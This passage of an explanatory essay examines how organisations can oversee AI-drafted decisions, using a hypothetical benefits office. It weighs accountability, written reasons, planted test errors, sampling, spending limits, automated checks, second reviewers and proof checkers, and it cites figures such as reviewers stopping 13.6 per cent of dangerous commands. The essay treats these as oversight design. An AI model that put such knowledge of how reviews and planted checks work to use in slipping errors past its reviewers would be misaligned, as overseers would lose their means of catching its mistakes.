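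Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of intelligence analysts who must decide whether countries are developing nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence fits both possibilities, so an analyst afraid of missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms. In a hypothetical benefits office, an officer has 20 borderline cases, ten of which deserve an award. If her manager questions her only about wrongful refusals, she can avoid them all by awarding benefits in all 20, but ten of those awards will be wrong and she will be no better at judging the evidence.

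Questioning signers about their decisions does the most damage when they know that the questioner trusts the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even when she thinks it is wrong.

The office must also decide whether to hold officers accountable for how they reached a decision or for whether it was right. Tetlock and Mellers warn that checks on the process can turn into a ritual, with everyone ticking a box, for instance, to confirm that they compared the statements. Measuring results encourages people to manipulate the measures. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.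 A benefits office that judged officers by how many of their refusals a tribunal overturned would reward them for refusing people who were unlikely to appeal. Asking about both the process and the result makes each kind of evasion harder.

### Written reasons and spot questions

Another proposal is for the signer to write her reasons in her own words before approving the draft. A benefits officer, for example, might have to name the fact that decided the case and the best evidence against her conclusion. This is likely to help because people remember text better when they produce it themselves, and the note would remain after she had forgotten the case.

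The direct evidence that written reasons improve a check is thinner than it may seem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites Buçinca's experiment as showing that people rely less on AI if they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But the three forcing designs in that experiment made people answer first, click or wait. None required them to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, so the results cannot establish that writing down reasons helps.

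Writing notes also takes time. At two minutes per note, an officer with 200 cases a day would spend 400 of her 480 working minutes on them.

Spot questioning would take less time. Each day, a colleague could pick one of the officer's cases at random and ask her about it before she reopens the file. According to the research on accountability, this should work best if she does not know which case it will be or which answer the colleague would prefer. The colleague should choose approved drafts as well as rejected ones, so that the officer cannot avoid questions by agreeing with the software.

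An office should test this proposal, too, before relying on it. It could randomly assign officers to write notes, to expect spot questions or to work as usual, and compare how many errors each group caught. Asking the officers about the same cases six months later would show whether either practice had helped them remember their reasons.

### Planted errors

Such a test requires the office to know which drafts are wrong. Neely recommends putting known errors into the work that reviewers check, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. Anthropic used planted errors in its Claude Code trial, where each tester saw one dangerous command. Airports use a similar method with baggage screeners. The scanner's software can add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards.

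Planted errors can also help an office to estimate how many real ones it misses. Suppose that it plants 100 errors over several months and officers catch 70. In the same period they find 140 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 200 of them:

140 ÷ 0.7 = 200

About 60 wrong drafts therefore got through, but this estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. A wrong date is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, but people often overlook missing evidence, as Park and colleagues found with missing steps in a model's reasoning. So when the office plants errors, it should remove facts from some drafts as well as change them.

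To keep the errors from reaching claimants, the software would have to withhold every planted draft, even if the officer approved it, and post the correct version instead. Officers should know that the office plants errors, but not where. Knowing this might also keep them more alert, because they would no longer expect nearly every draft to be right.

Neely argues that an organisation that cannot show its reviewers catching errors does not have a human in the loop. This goes too far, because reviewers can be good at their work before anyone measures it. But he is right that without a test, the organisation has little basis for telling a regulator that its reviews work. Even a good score on such a test measures only how well officers catch errors in general, so a tribunal cannot use it to establish whether the officer read a particular man's file.

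### Fewer sign-offs

All these designs require time. An officer who signs 200 cases in a 480-minute day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can do 32:

480 ÷ 15 = 32

The other 168 cases would then go through without a full human review. The office could choose the 32 at random. The law professor Nicholson Price proposes random audits for medical AI when clinicians do not review every case. He also wants developers to test how well these systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

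Random sampling does not necessarily catch more errors. Suppose that ten of the 200 drafts are wrong. A sample of 32 will contain 1.6 of them on average, and an officer who catches 80 per cent of the errors she sees will find about 1.3:

10 × (32 ÷ 200) × 0.8 ≈ 1.3

If she rushed through all 200 files, she would need to catch only 13 per cent of the errors to find as many as she would by sampling. Testers in the Claude Code trial stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, close to this break-even point, although checking a command is different work from reading a file. If rushed officers catch half of all errors, sampling would cut the number they find from five a day to about 1.3.

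Sampling is much better for learning. In a month of 20 working days, the officer would study 640 cases and find about 26 errors. If ten of them cited the same repealed rule, the office could correct the software and improve all 4,000 drafts it produces each month. Quick reviews of every case might catch some of these errors, but officers would have little time to work out what caused them.

The office could catch more errors by reviewing cases that are more likely to be wrong, such as those where the two statements conflict. If five of the day's ten errors were among the 32 riskiest cases, careful review would find four. But an office that reviewed only those cases would never learn about mistakes in drafts that looked safe. To find some of those too, it could use 24 of its 32 reviews for risky cases and eight for random ones.

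Quicker checking would also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Software could, for example, link each fact in a draft to the passage it came from. If this cut a full review from 15 minutes to 10, the officer could do 48 a day. The links would not reveal evidence that the draft had left out, so she would still need to read the statements.

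Under sampling, 168 people a day get no individual consideration from an officer. If one of them appeals, no officer can explain why the draft was accepted, because no officer reviewed it. The office can still defend the outcome from the file, and it may have good figures on how often the software is right. But it should not put an officer's signature under a statement that she reviewed the case, and it would need to meet the legal requirements for automated decisions.

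### Limits and automated checks

An office can reduce the harm from unreviewed drafts by restricting what the software can do. For example, if the software could approve only payments of up to $500, and no more than 20 a day, these payments could cost the office at most $10,000 a day, however badly the software or the signer performed. The manager who chose the limits would have had time to think about them, and could explain them a year later by producing the written rule.

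The limits would delay some urgent larger payments and let through small errors, such as a mistake that underpaid 20 people by $50 every day. Automated checks can catch some of these errors. A simple program could compare the resignation date in each letter with the date on the employer's form and confirm that the cited rule is still in force. Such a check works as well on the 200th case as on the first, as Anthropic's automated check did on dangerous commands.

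People may stop looking for whatever an automated aid does not flag. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments during simulated flights. Half had a computer aid that announced all but six of the 100 events requiring a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84. An automated check can therefore be worth having even if it makes people less watchful, but the office should test whether officers still notice the errors it does not cover.

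### A second reviewer

A second person can protect the claimant even if the signer has misunderstood the case. If two officers each catch 60 per cent of errors, and one is no more likely to miss an error because the other did, together they will catch 84 per cent:

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

They will do worse if both find the same errors hard to catch, or if they influence each other. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew simulated flights alone or in pairs. A computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but students could check it against other instruments, which they knew to be accurate. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Ordering students to verify the aid's instructions did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one.

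Training students about the two kinds of error did help. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change how many unannounced events they missed. This is encouraging for an office that wants a cheap improvement, though even the trained students followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions.

The pairs shared a screen, and one member also did multiplication problems, so the experiment did not test independent review. The experiment is better evidence against having a colleague sit beside the officer. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes how people who share a task can feel less responsible for it. A second officer who sees the first officer's signature may assume the first officer checked the facts.

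To be independent, the second officer would have to decide the case without seeing the draft or her colleague's answer. This doubles the work: if each officer spends 15 minutes on a case, eight hours of staff time covers only 16 cases. Most offices could therefore do this only for the most serious decisions. The office would also have two sets of reasons for each case, and could study the cases where the officers disagreed.

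### Actions that someone can undo

If nobody is likely to catch an error in advance, an office can make it easier to correct afterwards. It could send the man a provisional refusal that lists the facts it relies on, such as the date he resigned and the date of his first complaint, and give him ten days to correct them before the refusal becomes final. Because he was there, he may notice a wrong date more easily than any officer.

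This requires nothing from the signer, but someone has to read the recipient's reply. It would also delay the final decision, and it would not help people much if they did not understand the letter or were too ill to respond, so the office should still check a sample of the cases with no reply.

An agent that works on files can similarly move them to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. Other actions are harder to undo. Sending a correction doesn't make the recipient forget a mistaken email, and a late payment may arrive after the man has lost his home.

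### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to verify an AI system's proof with almost no understanding of how the system found it. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a precise formal language and confirms that every step follows from accepted rules. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came first.

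*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is a smaller space within the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, and it is invariant if the operator never moves any of its points outside it.

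For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space to allow infinitely many dimensions. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a bounded operator with no such subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

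An editor who has to approve a result for publication but cannot follow the construction can still run the proof checker herself, and it will give the same verdict every time. She does not need to know how the model came up with the idea, even if the model cannot explain it. The proof contains the reasons for believing the result, and anyone can check them years later.

She does need to verify that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the formal version had left out "infinite-dimensional", for instance, any operator on a one-dimensional space would have been a trivial counterexample, because the only subspaces of such a space are the origin and the space itself. If the statement had allowed a broader class called Banach spaces, the proof might only have repeated the counterexamples that Per Enflo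 and Charles Read published in the 1980s. In both cases the checker would have correctly accepted the proof, but the original problem would still have been open.

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than following the whole proof, and the signer could later say exactly what she had verified and what she had left to the machine.

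Few everyday decisions have a checker like this, because people cannot state precisely what would make them correct. The benefits rules allow a man to resign with "good cause", and two careful referees may disagree about whether unpaid shifts qualify. An office could write a narrower rule, such as requiring people to complain before resigning in order to have good cause. A program could then check whether a refusal followed from the rule and the dates. But the narrower rule might change the law, and some people with good cause would lose their benefits.

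Even with a perfect rule, the program would still have to accept the dates someone gave it. It would have no way to check whether the man had complained in person a week before he sent the message in the file. Unlike a mathematical proof, which contains everything the checker needs, a benefits decision depends on events that people remember differently.

Software can still reliably check parts of a decision. It can calculate the payment, confirm that an appeal arrived before the deadline, and make sure that the letter cites a rule in force. Officers could then concentrate on whether the man is telling the truth and whether his reason for leaving was good enough.

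### Choosing designs for the four jobs

The table matches each design to the jobs of catching errors, authorising or stopping an action, answering for it and learning from it.

| Design | Catching errors | Authorising or stopping | Answering later | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Mixed results | Signer can still refuse | Preserves her first view, but not her reasons | Disagreements may reveal a fault |
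| Expecting questions | Helps under some conditions | No direct effect | May help her remember | Answers may reveal weak checks |
| Written reasons | Plausible, but needs testing | Can delay approval until she writes them | Strong, if she wrote them herself | Useful if someone reads them |
| Planted errors | Measure how many people catch | No direct effect | No help with a particular case | Strong |
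| Fewer, longer reviews | More per case, but in fewer cases | Only in the cases reviewed | Only in the cases reviewed | Strong, if some are random |
| Fixed limits | Stop only what exceeds them | Strong | Whoever set them can explain them | Little |
| Automated checks | Strong for errors someone anticipated | Can block an action | Can show which checks it passed | Logs may reveal patterns |
| Independent second review | Should help, if misses differ | Can require two approvals | Two people may have reasons | Disagreements are useful |
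| Reversible actions | Give others time to find them | Allow a late stop | No direct effect | Useful if someone records reversals |
| Proof checker | Very strong for the formal statement | Can block a result without a valid proof | The proof gives the reasons | Depends on what people learn from the proof |

The designs that most help a signer answer for a decision later also take the most time. A benefits office could run automated checks on all 200 drafts, send provisional refusals, and reserve its officers for full reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. If the officer spent two minutes writing her reasons after each 15-minute review and ten minutes a day answering spot questions, she could complete 27 reviews a day instead of 32. The office would have to decide whether having reasons to give those 27 people justifies doing five fewer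 reviews.
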